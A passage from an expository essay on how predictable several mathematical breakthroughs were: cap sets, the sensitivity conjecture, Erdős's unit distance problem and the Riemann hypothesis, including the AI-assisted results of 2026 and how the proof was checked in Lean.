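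Both bounds are 3ⁿ divided by a modest factor. The largest known cap sets were far smaller. *Caps and progression-free sets in ℤₘⁿ* (2019) describes a construction, starting from an example with 480 features, that has more than 2.217ⁿ cards. The main question was whether the true maximum grows almost as fast as 3ⁿ or only like cⁿ for some c below 3. Ellenberg and Gijswijt wrote in *On large subsets of F_qⁿ with no three-term arithmetic progression* (2016) that there was "no consensus" on the answer. A similar problem about whole numbers suggested growth close to 3ⁿ. The three cards of a set are evenly spaced when one counts 0, 1, 2 and then returns to 0, and Behrend had shown in 1946 that surprisingly large collections of whole numbers contain no three evenly spaced members.

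In early May 2016 Croot, Lev and Pach solved a close relative of the cap set problem, in which each number on a card can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. They lowered the bound from nearly 4ⁿ to about 3.61ⁿ, the first exponential saving for any problem of this sort. They used polynomials, whereas nearly everyone since Roth's work in the 1950s had used Fourier analysis, which breaks a set into waves. Within about three weeks Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt had independently extended the idea to cap sets. They combined their nearly identical arguments in a joint paper dated 27 May, proving that for large n a cap set has fewer than 2.756ⁿ cards. With 100 features, the new bound is about 1/4,800 of the deck, down from a fiftieth.

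### Why a cap set cannot be large

The proof uses polynomials with one variable for each feature and no exponent above 2. All arithmetic is modulo 3. There are 3ⁿ such monomials, for example x₁²x₃, and every way of labelling the cards with 0s, 1s and 2s corresponds to exactly one polynomial. Let m(d) be the number of monomials of degree at most d, and let A be a cap set with |A| cards.

1. Write −A for the cards that result from swapping the 1s and 2s on every card in A. Consider the polynomials of degree at most d that are zero on every card outside −A. This imposes 3ⁿ − |A| conditions on m(d) coefficients, so at least m(d) − 3ⁿ + |A| degrees of freedom remain. One of these polynomials, P, is therefore nonzero on at least that many cards.
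2. Make a table with a row and a column for each card in A, and enter P(a + b) in row a and column b. If a and b are different cards, a + b cannot be in −A, because some card c in A would then satisfy a + b + c = 0 and the three would form a set. So P(a + b) is zero everywhere off the diagonal. On the diagonal, a + a is the same as −a, so the number of nonzero entries is the number of cards on which P is nonzero.
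3. Multiply out P(a + b). Each term is a monomial in a times a monomial in b, and their degrees add up to at most d, so one of them has degree at most d/2. Grouping the terms by that monomial turns the table into a sum of at most 2m(d/2) simple tables, in which each entry is a number for its row times a number for its column. A diagonal table with k nonzero entries needs at least k simple tables. So P is nonzero on at most 2m(d/2) cards.
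4. Together these steps give |A| ≤ 2m(d/2) + 3ⁿ − m(d). Choose d = 4n/3. The monomials of degree above 4n/3 match up with those of degree below 2n/3, since one can replace each exponent e by 2 − e. Hence |A| ≤ 3m(2n/3).

The exponents 0, 1 and 2 average 1, so a typical monomial in n variables has degree about n. The share of monomials with degree at most 2n/3 shrinks exponentially as n grows.

For the SET deck, 15 monomials have degree at most 2, so the new method's bound is 45 cards. Meshulam's formula gives 40, and the true maximum is 20. The new method improves on Meshulam's bound only when the cards have more features.

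Zeilberger (2016), in *A Motivated Rendition of the Ellenberg-Gijswijt Gorgeous proof*, wrote that the result had "amazed the combinatorial world". The same argument applies to a three-coloured version of the problem, and Pebody (2016), in *Proof of a Conjecture of Kleinberg-Sawin-Speyer*, proved that the bound is essentially exact for that version. The method therefore cannot improve the bound much.

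The earlier bounds, from 1982, 1995 and 2011, all have c = 3 when written in the form cⁿ. The only hint of another approach was a 2012 paper in which Lev recovered Meshulam's bound without Fourier analysis. By the definition used for the other cases, the warning time was about three weeks. In April 2016, an observer might have given a one-in-fifty chance that someone would prove a bound with c below 3 within a year, and an even chance after reading Croot, Lev and Pach's paper in May.

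### Sensitivity and the corners of a cube

A Boolean function takes n bits, each 0 or 1, and returns 0 or 1. Its sensitivity measures how easily changing one bit can change the output.

Suppose a function of four bits returns 1 if, from left to right, the bits either never fall or never rise, and 0 otherwise. It returns 1 for 0000, 0011 and 1110, and 0 for 0100 and 1001. Starting from 0000, changing the second or third bit alone changes the output, but changing the first or fourth does not, so the sensitivity at 0000 is 2. It is also 2 at each of the other fifteen inputs. The sensitivity of the function is the highest of these numbers, which is 2.

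Block sensitivity allows changes to several bits at once. It is the largest number of non-overlapping groups of bits such that changing every bit in any one group changes the answer. At 0000, three such groups are the second bit, the third bit, and the first and fourth bits together, so this function's block sensitivity is 3.

Nisan and Szegedy asked around 1990 whether block sensitivity is always at most some fixed power of sensitivity. Block sensitivity was already known to be related in this way to many other measures of a function's complexity, including the number of bits an algorithm must read to compute it. The sensitivity conjecture was that the answer is yes, which would add sensitivity to these measures. The best proven bound on block sensitivity was exponential in the sensitivity, but in the worst known examples it was only quadratic.

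In 1992 Gotsman and Linial reduced the conjecture to a question about cubes. Each string of n bits is a corner of an n-dimensional cube, and an edge joins two corners that differ in one bit. Half of the corners, those with an even number of 1s, have no edges between them. The question is whether any set of more than half of the corners must include a corner with many neighbours in the set. Dong (2019) explains in *On Induced Subgraphs of the Hamming Graph* that a lower bound of n^c on this number of neighbours, for some positive constant c, would be equivalent to the sensitivity conjecture.

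The link works through the degree of a function, which is the degree of the polynomial that computes it. For a function of n bits, a corner is marked if the function is 1 there and the corner has an odd number of 1s, or if the function is 0 there and the corner has an even number of 1s. Neighbouring corners differ in whether their number of 1s is odd or even, so if both are marked, or both unmarked, the function has different values at them. Each such neighbour adds 1 to the sensitivity at a corner. The function has degree n exactly when either the marked or the unmarked corners are a majority. If every majority contains a corner with many neighbours in it, every function of degree n has high sensitivity. Functions of lower degree reduce to this case, and Nisan and Szegedy had already connected degree with block sensitivity.

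In 1988, Chung, Füredi, Graham and Seymour proved that some chosen corner of the cube always has at least about ½ log₂ n chosen neighbours, and found an example where none has more than √n, rounded up. For n = 10,000 these bounds are about 7 and 100. They were still the best known in 2019.

### Huang's proof, worked for the square

Hao Huang of Emory University proved in July 2019 that the lower bound is √n (Huang, 2019, *Induced subgraphs of hypercubes and a proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture*). The square is the case n = 2, and the claim is that any three of its four corners include one with at least √2 neighbours among them, which means two. The proof starts with a table A that has a 0 for each pair of corners without an edge and a 1 or −1 for each pair with one:

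| | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **00** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **01** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **10** | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| **11** | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

1. Multiply A by itself. Each diagonal entry of A² is 2, because every corner has two edges. The entry for 00 and 11 adds up the two routes between them, which contribute 1 × 1 and 1 × (−1), so it is 0. The minus sign makes the routes between the other opposite corners cancel too. So A² is 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere.
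2. An eigenvalue of A is a number λ for which some list v of four numbers, not all zero, satisfies Av = λv. Applying A twice gives λ² = 2, so λ is √2 or −√2. A 4-by-4 table like this one has four eigenvalues, and they add up to the sum of its diagonal, which is 0. Two of them are therefore √2, and the lists v with Av = √2v form a two-dimensional family.
3. Remove one corner, say 11. A two-dimensional family always has a member, other than the zero list, whose entry at a given corner is 0. Here it is √2, 1, 1, 0, in the order of the table.
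4. Among the three remaining corners, find the one with the largest entry, ignoring signs. It is 00, with entry √2. Multiplying this entry by √2 gives the sum of its neighbours' entries, each with a plus or minus sign. None of these is larger than the entry itself, so there must be at least √2 neighbours. The number of neighbours is whole, so there are two.

Three corners of a square obviously form an L, but the same four steps work in every dimension. The table for n dimensions consists of two copies of the table for n − 1, one with its signs reversed, and 1s that join matching corners. Its square has n on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so half of the table's 2ⁿ eigenvalues are √n. If all but 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 corners are removed, one of the lists for √n is zero on every removed corner, so some remaining corner must have at least √n remaining neighbours. For the third step, Huang used Cauchy's interlace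 theorem, a standard result on eigenvalues.

Combined with the known links, Huang's theorem implies that block sensitivity is at most the fourth power of sensitivity. Without the minus signs in the table, the proof would fail. The eigenvalues for the square would be 2, 0, 0 and −2, and removing a corner would guarantee only that the largest remaining eigenvalue is at least 0.

Algebraists already knew the pattern of signs. Mathews (2019), in *The sensitivity conjecture, induced subgraphs of cubes, and Clifford algebras*, rewrote the proof using Clifford algebras, which date from the nineteenth century, and noted that Tao and Karasev had made related connections.

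The proof came 27 years after the 1992 reduction, but that interval overstates how much warning anyone had. Surveys listed many statements equivalent to the conjecture, and nothing suggested that the cube question would be the one solved. In 2018, a complexity theorist would have had little reason to put the chance of a proof within ten years above one in ten.

### Erdős's unit distances

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. A row of points spaced 1 apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by using a longer distance in the grid. The number 1,105 is a sum of two squares in four ways: 4² + 33², 9² + 32², 12² + 31² and 23² + 24². Each sum gives eight steps between grid points, depending on the order and signs of the two numbers, so a point far from the edge has 32 others at distance √1105. Shrinking the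 grid until that distance is 1 gives nearly 16n pairs.

Numbers with more prime factors of the right kind allow more steps, but they also need bigger grids. With the best choice, Erdős obtained about n^(1 + c/ln ln n) pairs, for some constant c. Since ln ln n grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the exponent falls towards 1. Erdős conjectured that no pattern gives essentially more pairs. In 1982 he offered $300 for a proof or disproof, and by 1995 the prize was $500.

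Erdős also proved an upper bound of about n^(3/2), using the fact that two circles of radius 1 cross at most twice. Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter lowered the exponent to 4/3 in 1984. After that, neither exponent changed for 42 years.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* proves that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are infinitely many n for which some set of n points has at least n^(1+δ) unit distances. The model was not a specialist mathematics system, and OpenAI had tried it on a collection of Erdős's problems. It was asked for a proof or a disproof and told that partial progress would not count.

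### More steps from richer number systems

The Gaussian integers are the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. They form a square grid in the plane. Some primes split into two factors in this system, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing one factor by the other gives (3 + 4i)/5, a step of length exactly 1 that goes 3/5 across and 4/5 up. With t such primes, choosing which factor of each goes on top gives 2ᵗ different steps.

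A number field is a larger system of this kind that also contains roots such as √5. Its degree, D, is the number of ordinary fractions needed to specify a number in it. The Gaussian system has degree 2, and adding √5 makes it 4. In a suitable field of degree D, a single prime splits into D/2 pairs of factors, so t primes give up to 2^(tD/2) unit steps. In *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), on his blog What's new, Tao roughly estimates that a pattern with room for all these steps needs about n = T^(tD/2) points, where T is the typical size of the primes. Each point then has about n^(ln 2/ln T) partners at distance 1.

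Erdős kept the degree fixed and used more and more primes. This makes T grow, so the gain in the exponent shrinks. OpenAI's model instead kept the primes fixed and let the degree grow, so the gain stays the same however large the pattern is.

The construction has two losses to overcome. Numbers in these fields often factor in more than one way, a problem Kummer had met in his work on Fermat's Last Theorem, so only some of the possible steps survive. The numbers also become more thinly spread as the degree rises. The construction therefore needs fields of ever higher degree in which each loss is at most a fixed factor per unit of degree and the chosen primes still split completely. Golod and Shafarevich had found fields with controlled losses in the 1960s, and Hajir and Maire had later shown how to choose the primes that split. With enough primes, the gain outweighs the losses.

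The last step produces points in the plane. A number such as 1 + √5 has a second image, 1 − √5. A number in a field of degree D has D/2 such images in the plane, counting each mirror-image pair once. The model took all the numbers with a fixed denominator whose images all lie inside a disc of fixed size, and plotted one image of each. No two points coincide, and every unit step still has length 1.

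The δ in the first proof would have been tiny. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, gave a simpler proof that uses a single splitting prime, 101, with δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, raised δ to 0.014, which means about 1% more pairs per point each time the number of points doubles. The online table *Erdős unit distance exponent* shows δ reaching 0.0358 within a week, through work by people and ChatGPT. It also quotes Sawin's estimate that this method cannot exceed about 0.243, below the 1/3 needed to match the 1984 bound.

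Going by the exponents alone, even at 0.0358 the new patterns probably overtake the best grids only when the number of points has around a hundred million digits, so no computer search could have found them.

### What mathematicians had expected

Most experts believed Erdős's conjecture. Alon and others had proved that it holds for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane, which seemed to support it. Tim Gowers, one of Alon's co-authors, had thought a little about the problem, but it had never occurred to him to try to disprove it. The conjecture would imply another of Erdős's, on how many different distances n points must have. Guth and Katz had nearly settled that one, so Gowers expected a proof of the first to follow eventually. On 16 April 2026, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, put unit distances on a list of the top ten. He thought AI would eventually make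 progress on a couple of them, but not within five weeks.

Some people had come close to the right idea. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample in number fields of bounded degree. He had thought of increasing the degree, but that seemed "very scary" because so many quantities change at once. Will Sawin explained that the approach looked hopeless because the best pattern in any one field, however complicated, is only as good as Erdős's, and nothing suggested that a sequence of fields would do better.

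According to Bloom, a human would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove it, believe in number fields and know the relevant theory. Melanie Matchett Wood thought the experts who wrote the paper would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same amount of time looking for one a month earlier. She added that nobody had any particular reason to assemble them.

Later work supports her view that the solution was within reach. Tao described an intermediate construction, found with Anthropic's model Mythos, in which the degree and the number of primes grow together, and he could imagine people finding it first and then refining it. Alpöge gave a one-page elementary disproof of Erdős's original 1946 statement, though the disproof's gain is smaller than a fixed power. Reservoir, an index of Lean projects, includes a formal version. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026),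 a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found the central idea of OpenAI's construction after 15 rounds of exploration without internet access. But all of these came after May 2026, when people knew that the conjecture was false.

### Short proofs of old problems

All three proofs are short. Ellenberg and Gijswijt's paper is a few pages long, Huang's main argument fills about two, and Alon and colleagues' proof for unit distances takes about four. The tools already existed. Croot, Lev and Pach's argument uses only linear algebra, Cauchy's interlace theorem dates from the nineteenth century, and the number fields had been in the literature for decades. Bill Gasarch wrote in Computational Complexity's *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026) that the ideas for the unit distance proof existed but "the right combination was hard to find".

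Many people had tried to solve these problems. Alon thought that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had considered the unit distance problem, and Huang mentions numerous attempts on sensitivity over almost thirty years. But little of this effort went into the approaches that worked. Cap set specialists mostly used Fourier analysis, and almost everyone who worked on unit distances was trying to prove a false statement.

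| Problem | Record before the solution | Result that opened the route | Warning time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cap sets | Nearly 3ⁿ since 1982 | Croot, Lev and Pach, May 2016 | About 3 weeks |
| Sensitivity | About ½ log₂ n neighbours since 1988 | Gotsman and Linial, 1992 | 27 years |
| Unit distances | Exponent 1 since 1946 | None that anyone recognised | None |

Daniel Litt, another co-author of the unit distance paper, compared the paper's solution with Huang's proof and with Zeev Dvir's short proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture. He thought such cases had been rare but that many more might soon be found, because AI systems now work through lists of problems that specialists had approached from only one direction.

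Steady progress would not have made a breakthrough much easier to predict. Gasarch contrasts unit distances with Erdős's problem on the number of different distances, where many papers improved the bound over several decades. Experts had observed that the existing techniques could never get past an exponent of 8/9. Guth and Katz then used new techniques to reach almost the full conjecture in a single step.

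A stalled record is more informative when someone can explain why it has stalled. The exponent in the upper bound for unit distances has stood at 4/3 since 1984. Tao points out that 4/3 is exactly right if a parabola replaces the circle in the definition of distance, so any improvement must use some property of circles that parabolas lack. The records for cap sets and the cube question had also stalled before 2016 and 2019 respectively, but nobody had shown that improving them would take more than a different method.

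## The Riemann hypothesis

Specialists on the Riemann hypothesis could follow several records, some of which were still improving in the 2020s, but they knew why none was likely to lead to a proof. The approach that succeeded in November 2026 became apparent only in the preceding six weeks.

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which begins as an infinite sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

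The sum is finite when s is greater than 1. For example, ζ(2) is π²/6, or about 1.645. Euler discovered that the product of 1/(1 − 1/pˢ) over all primes p has the same value, so the function contains information about all the primes. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers s = β + iγ. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points, whose real parts β all lie between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that β is ½ at all of these other points, which would put them all on a vertical line called the critical line. From here on, "zeros" means only these other points.

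A number near x has about a 1/ln x chance of being prime. Adding up these chances gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to x, and the zeros of the zeta function determine the estimate's error. Each zero contributes a wave whose height grows like x^β, where β is the zero's real part. If β is always ½, the error is never much more than √x, apart from a logarithmic factor, but a single zero with β = 0.9 would repeatedly push it up to about x^0.9. For x = 10²⁰, where √x is ten billion, the estimate is too high by only 222,744,644, out of more than two billion billion primes.

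The hypothesis is also equivalent to the statement that M(x), the sum of scores from the Mertens conjecture, eventually stays below any given power of x with an exponent above ½, such as x^0.51 or x^0.501. This is slightly weaker than what Mertens conjectured.

### The share of zeros on the critical line

G. H. Hardy proved in 1914 that infinitely many zeros lie on the critical line, but they could still have been a vanishing fraction of the total. Mathematicians then tried to prove that the fraction was large. They count the zeros with γ between 0 and T, work out what share of them is on the line, and let T grow. Claude (2026), in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, gives the history of this record, which it broke. The shares here are rounded down:

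| Year | Author | Share of zeros proved to be on the line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1942 | Selberg | above 0%, by a small amount that he did not calculate |
| 1974 | Levinson | 33.3% |
| 1983 | Conrey | 36.5% |
| 1989 | Conrey | 40.8% |
| 2012 | Feng | 41.0% |
| 2020 | Pratt, Robles, Zaharescu and Zeindler | 41.6% |
| August 2026 | Claude | 67.2% |

Norman Levinson introduced a method in 1974 that every later entry up to 2020 relies on. As Pratt, Robles and colleagues explain in *More than five-twelfths of the zeros of ζ*, the method multiplies a function built from ζ by a "mollifier", a finite sum that damps ζ's large values. It then calculates A, the average square of the product along a line slightly to the left of the critical line. The share of zeros on the critical line is at least 1 − (ln A)/R, where R measures how far to the left the other line is. If R is 1.3 and A is 2.35, the share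 is at least 34%. If the mollifier works badly and A is 4, the bound is −7%, which gives no information.

Longer mollifiers usually work better, but mathematicians need stronger theorems to calculate A for them. Conrey got past two fifths in 1989 with estimates of exponential sums, of a kind that Zhang later used for prime gaps. The last gains were tiny, and the proof of one of them, to 41.28%, had a gap that Pratt and Robles later repaired.

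Between 1974 and 2020, the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line rose from four twelfths to five twelfths, or one twelfth in 46 years. At that pace, the remaining seven twelfths would take 322 years, until 2342.

Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the line, in the limiting sense, would not have proved the hypothesis. If one pair of zeros lay off the line near γ = 10, another near 100, another near 1,000, and so on, there would be 24 exceptions among about four trillion zeros up to a height of 10¹², and the share on the line would approach 100% as the height grew. Granville and Heath-Brown's theorem that Fermat's claim holds for almost all exponents also allowed exceptions.

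### The zero-free region and the number of exceptions

Two other records concerned zeros that might lie far from the critical line. In the 1890s mathematicians proved that no zero lies within a certain distance of the line β = 1, but this distance shrinks as γ grows, roughly in proportion to 1/ln γ. At a height of 10¹⁰⁰ the zero-free region is about eight times narrower than at 10¹². Vinogradov and Korobov widened it slightly in 1958, and for the next 68 years nobody found a better formula for its width at great heights. Nobody could rule out zeros with real parts of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on at greater and greater heights.

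The second record limits how many such zeros there can be. In 2024 Larry Guth and James Maynard improved a bound from 1940. Their result implies that primes appear with the expected frequency in every interval of length about x^(17/30) near x, down from x^(7/12). Near 10³⁰, this shortens the intervals from about 3 × 10¹⁷ to about 10¹⁷, while the Riemann hypothesis would give about 10¹⁵. The result excited number theorists, but Quanta Magazine's *'Sensational' Proof Delivers New Insights Into Prime Numbers* says that mathematicians had no idea how to prove the hypothesis itself.

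### What people expected in mid-2026

*The Riemann hypothesis is a million-dollar math problem* (Howlett, 2026) reported in May that hardly anyone was trying to solve it. Alex Kontorovich, a number theorist at Rutgers, said that "nothing is happening" and that he didn't expect that to change. Maynard said he had no good idea how to start. Andrew Sutherland of MIT had said at a workshop in October 2024 that if an AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians' jobs would be the least of our problems.

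A few mathematicians had long-running approaches. *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a survey from February, covers the statistical resemblance between the zeros and the eigenvalues of random matrices, and a trace formula approach that its author began in 1998. Neither had led to a plan with a known list of missing steps, as Hamilton's programme had for the Poincaré conjecture.

Forecasters were about as pessimistic as the specialists. In November 2025, forecasters on Metaculus answering *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) put the chance at 38%. Their median date for the next solution of any Millennium Prize problem was September 2031, and for the Riemann hypothesis it was December 2059, though only 21 people had answered that question. In April 2026, Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* stood at 29% for a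 solution to at least one of the 129 before 2027, so the implied odds for one of the hardest were far lower.

Two months later, traders in Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* gave a 3% chance of an award before 2027 and 13% before 2028. These odds are harder to interpret, because the market requires an official announcement by the Clay Mathematics Institute. Clay awarded the prize for Perelman's proof in 2010, seven years after his last paper.

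### Claude's record of August 2026

In the summer of 2026 Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic, the model tried 650 ideas of its own, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's arguments. His later messages were mostly encouragement such as "keep going". The two sessions produced 31 million output tokens.

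One of the copies produced the main idea on the night of 3 August, and Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) is an annotated transcript of that copy's work. The copy had been told to put an upper limit on the number of zeros off the critical line by counting the negative eigenvalues of a certain matrix. After about fifty minutes it concluded that the count was zero in every range it could compute, so there was nothing to measure. Ninety minutes later it tried counting the positive eigenvalues instead and proved that at least half of the zeros are on the line. The coordinating copy responded, "my prior is that it's wrong", but the argument held up, and a run the next morning raised the share to two thirds. Anthropic later sorted all the attempts and found two that had contributed core ideas, and thirty on the hypothesis itself that had ended in refutations or dead ends or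 gone unused.

The matrix comes from a formula of André Weil's. One can calculate its entries either from the zeros in some range of heights or from the primes. The argument is easiest to follow with 300 zeros:

1. A simple zero on the critical line, meaning one that is not a double or triple zero, contributes an eigenvalue of 1. Both its contribution to the sum of the eigenvalues and its contribution to the sum of their squares are therefore 1.
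2. Zeros off the line come in pairs, mirror images of each other. Each pair contributes one positive and one negative eigenvalue, which add up to 2. The positive one must be more than 2, so the squares add up to more than 4, or more than 2 for each zero. A double zero on the line contributes an eigenvalue of 2, which also gives 2 for each zero.
3. The sum of all the eigenvalues is the number of zeros, 300. The primes show that the sum of the squares is about 4/3 of that, or 400.
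4. If s of the zeros are simple and on the line, the sum of the squares is at least s + 2(300 − s). This can't exceed 400, so s is at least 200.

In reality, the contributions of different zeros overlap, and much of the work was proving a matrix inequality that gives the same answer despite the overlap. A better choice of matrix raises the figure from two thirds to 67.25%.

Most of the ingredients had already been published. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery showed, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that at least two thirds of the zeros are simple. Papers by Aryan in 2022 and by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh in 2024 showed that his calculation with primes was valid without that assumption. Goldston and Suriajaya then identified the one place where the argument still needed the hypothesis and asked what would follow if someone could remove that dependence. A specialist who followed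 these papers could have seen that a large jump in the record was possible, but extrapolating the table would not have shown it, because every previous entry since 1974 came from Levinson's method. At the 1974–2020 pace, the increase from 41.6% to 67.2% would have taken about 140 years.

No argument based on the information this method uses can prove that more than about 68.2% of the zeros are simple. The same information also holds for some relatives of the zeta function that are known to have zeros off the line, so no argument based on it alone can prove the Riemann hypothesis. The twin prime conjecture faces a similar barrier. Claude's paper says that its results have "no bearing on the Riemann hypothesis in either direction", and Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, Maynard said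 that the record had needed a real new idea and that Claude seemed to have found one, but that he saw no pathway from any of these approaches to the hypothesis.

### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of AI-generated mathematics that included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the claim that the real parts of the zeta function's zeros never exceed some fixed number below 1. OpenAI's main paper proves it with 7/8, and a second paper proves it differently with 11/12. According to *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026), the main theorem also covers the Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe how primes are spread among remainders, and OpenAI supplied a formal proof in Lean for these and for zeta.

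With an exponent of 7/8, the error in the estimated number of primes up to 10⁴⁰ is at most about 10³⁵, or roughly one in a thousand, ignoring logarithmic factors. The full hypothesis would reduce this bound to about 10²⁰. Before October, nobody could prove any bound of the form x^θ with θ below 1.

Ji (2026), in *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)*, gives a shorter version of the argument that reaches only 599/600. It uses Gauss sums, which add up points on a circle after multiplying each by a sign or another simple factor. For example, if five points are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1, starting at 1, and the four points other than 1 are given the signs +, −, −, +, those four add up to 0.618 + 1.618 = 2.236, which is √5. Ji uses Gauss sums for the Gaussian integers, with fourth roots of 1 (1, i, −1 and −i) in place of the signs.

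1. If c is a Gaussian integer that no square of a prime divides, the square of its Gauss sum is its Mertens-style score, +1 or −1, multiplied by simple known factors. Gauss sums therefore give a new way to get at the scores.
2. Ji combines many of these Gauss sums into one large weighted total and estimates it in two ways. The first uses the symmetries of Gauss sums. It shows that the total is at most about X^(642/576), where X is the size of the numbers involved.
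3. The second shows that the same total is about X^(67/576) × S(X), plus errors. Here S(X) is a smoothed relative of M(x) for Gaussian integers.
4. Dividing the first estimate by X^(67/576) shows that S(X) is at most about X^(575/576). The errors in the second estimate weaken this slightly, to X^(599/600).
5. A zero with real part β would make S(X) reach about X^β for arbitrarily large X. No zero can therefore have a real part above 599/600.

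OpenAI's proofs use cube roots of 1 and a different number system, and reach much better constants. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof combined existing concepts, though mathematicians had long expected any such proof to need new ones. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Some of those ideas were his own, according to Georgia Tech's *Dunn's Research Contributes to OpenAI's Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*. He and Maksym Radziwiłł published a major paper on cubic Gauss sums in 2024. Radziwiłł said that, in a sense, most of the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker version.

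Nobody seems to have treated the work on Gauss sums as a route to zeta's zeros, though Claude had come close in its August session. Its list of ideas included looking for a zero-free half-plane using several kinds of object, among them "metaplectic covers", where Gauss sums of this type naturally arise. The list described the idea as "Low probability, enormous payoff".

Others extended the result within days. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) appeared on 12 October. By the end of the month, Axiom Math had a version for the zeta functions of other number systems, with a Lean proof, and *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) covered an even wider family of functions.

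### Alpöge and Claude's proof

Levent Alpöge, one of the two Anthropic mathematicians who had checked the August paper, released a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. The proof derives from an earlier argument about equations modulo a prime. Helmut Hasse proved in the 1930s that the number of solutions of an elliptic curve modulo a prime q differs from q by at most 2√q. This bound is the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for such curves, with √q in the role of √x. The example curve in the section on Fermat's Last Theorem had an excess of 4 modulo 11, which is within the bound of 2√11, or about 6.6. Weil proved the corresponding bound for all curves in the 1940s, and Pierre Deligne extended it to equations in more variables in 1974.

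In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a more elementary proof for many curves. He constructed a polynomial of fairly low degree that has a root at every solution, with each root repeated many times. A polynomial has no more roots than its degree, counting repeats, so if one of degree 1,200 has a tenfold root at every solution, there are at most 120 solutions. An error as small as √q requires roots that repeat about √q times.

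Mathematicians check a polynomial for repeated roots by differentiating it, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude instead used theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function, such as a modular form, into another. Each lift stands in for one more repetition of a root. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of about √X lifts, so primes up to a million would need about a thousand.

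Alpöge has published dates for the earlier steps:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 6 October | A determinant that plays the part of Stepanov's polynomial |
| 6 October onwards | The determinant gives a case of Weil's positivity condition, which amounts to Stepanov's argument without repeated roots |
| 9 October | On certain elliptic curves, repeated differentiation gives values divisible by high powers of a prime |
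| 19 October onwards | A new proof of Weil's and Deligne's theorems that needs only the signs of certain terms, and a plan to copy it for whole numbers with theta functions |
| 20 October | A switch from the Mertens scores to weights on the primes and their powers |

They then found a way to get double roots, and Alpöge realised that more theta lifts would give more repetitions. He had steered the work towards a simplified setting where two of the ideas could combine, but says Claude then went far ahead of him, into areas where he had little expertise.

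The first date is the day of OpenAI's release, probably not by coincidence. Alpöge says he recognised one of OpenAI's less prominent arguments as Stepanov's method without repeated roots. The 19 October plan also starts from the fact that theta functions can produce the Mertens scores, which is closely related to the first step of Ji's proof.

### How people checked it

Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code, because the written version was more than 250,000 pages long, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The code had 17 million lines. Eight days before, Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any such proof, and the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities answered them in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*:

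- The formal statement is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

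*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo that also finished on 21 November. It found no errors in the 175,187 files and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The code also proves the hypothesis for all Dirichlet L-functions. On 25 November Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. It passed Rubinstein's checks a day later.

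On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. A year earlier, specialists would probably have needed months to judge either proof.

Mathematicians have been slower to understand the proof than to check it. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models, but it still reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it does not prove. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the theatre when the number theorist Jack Thorne lectured on the proof in Cambridge on 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

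### Which signals gave warning

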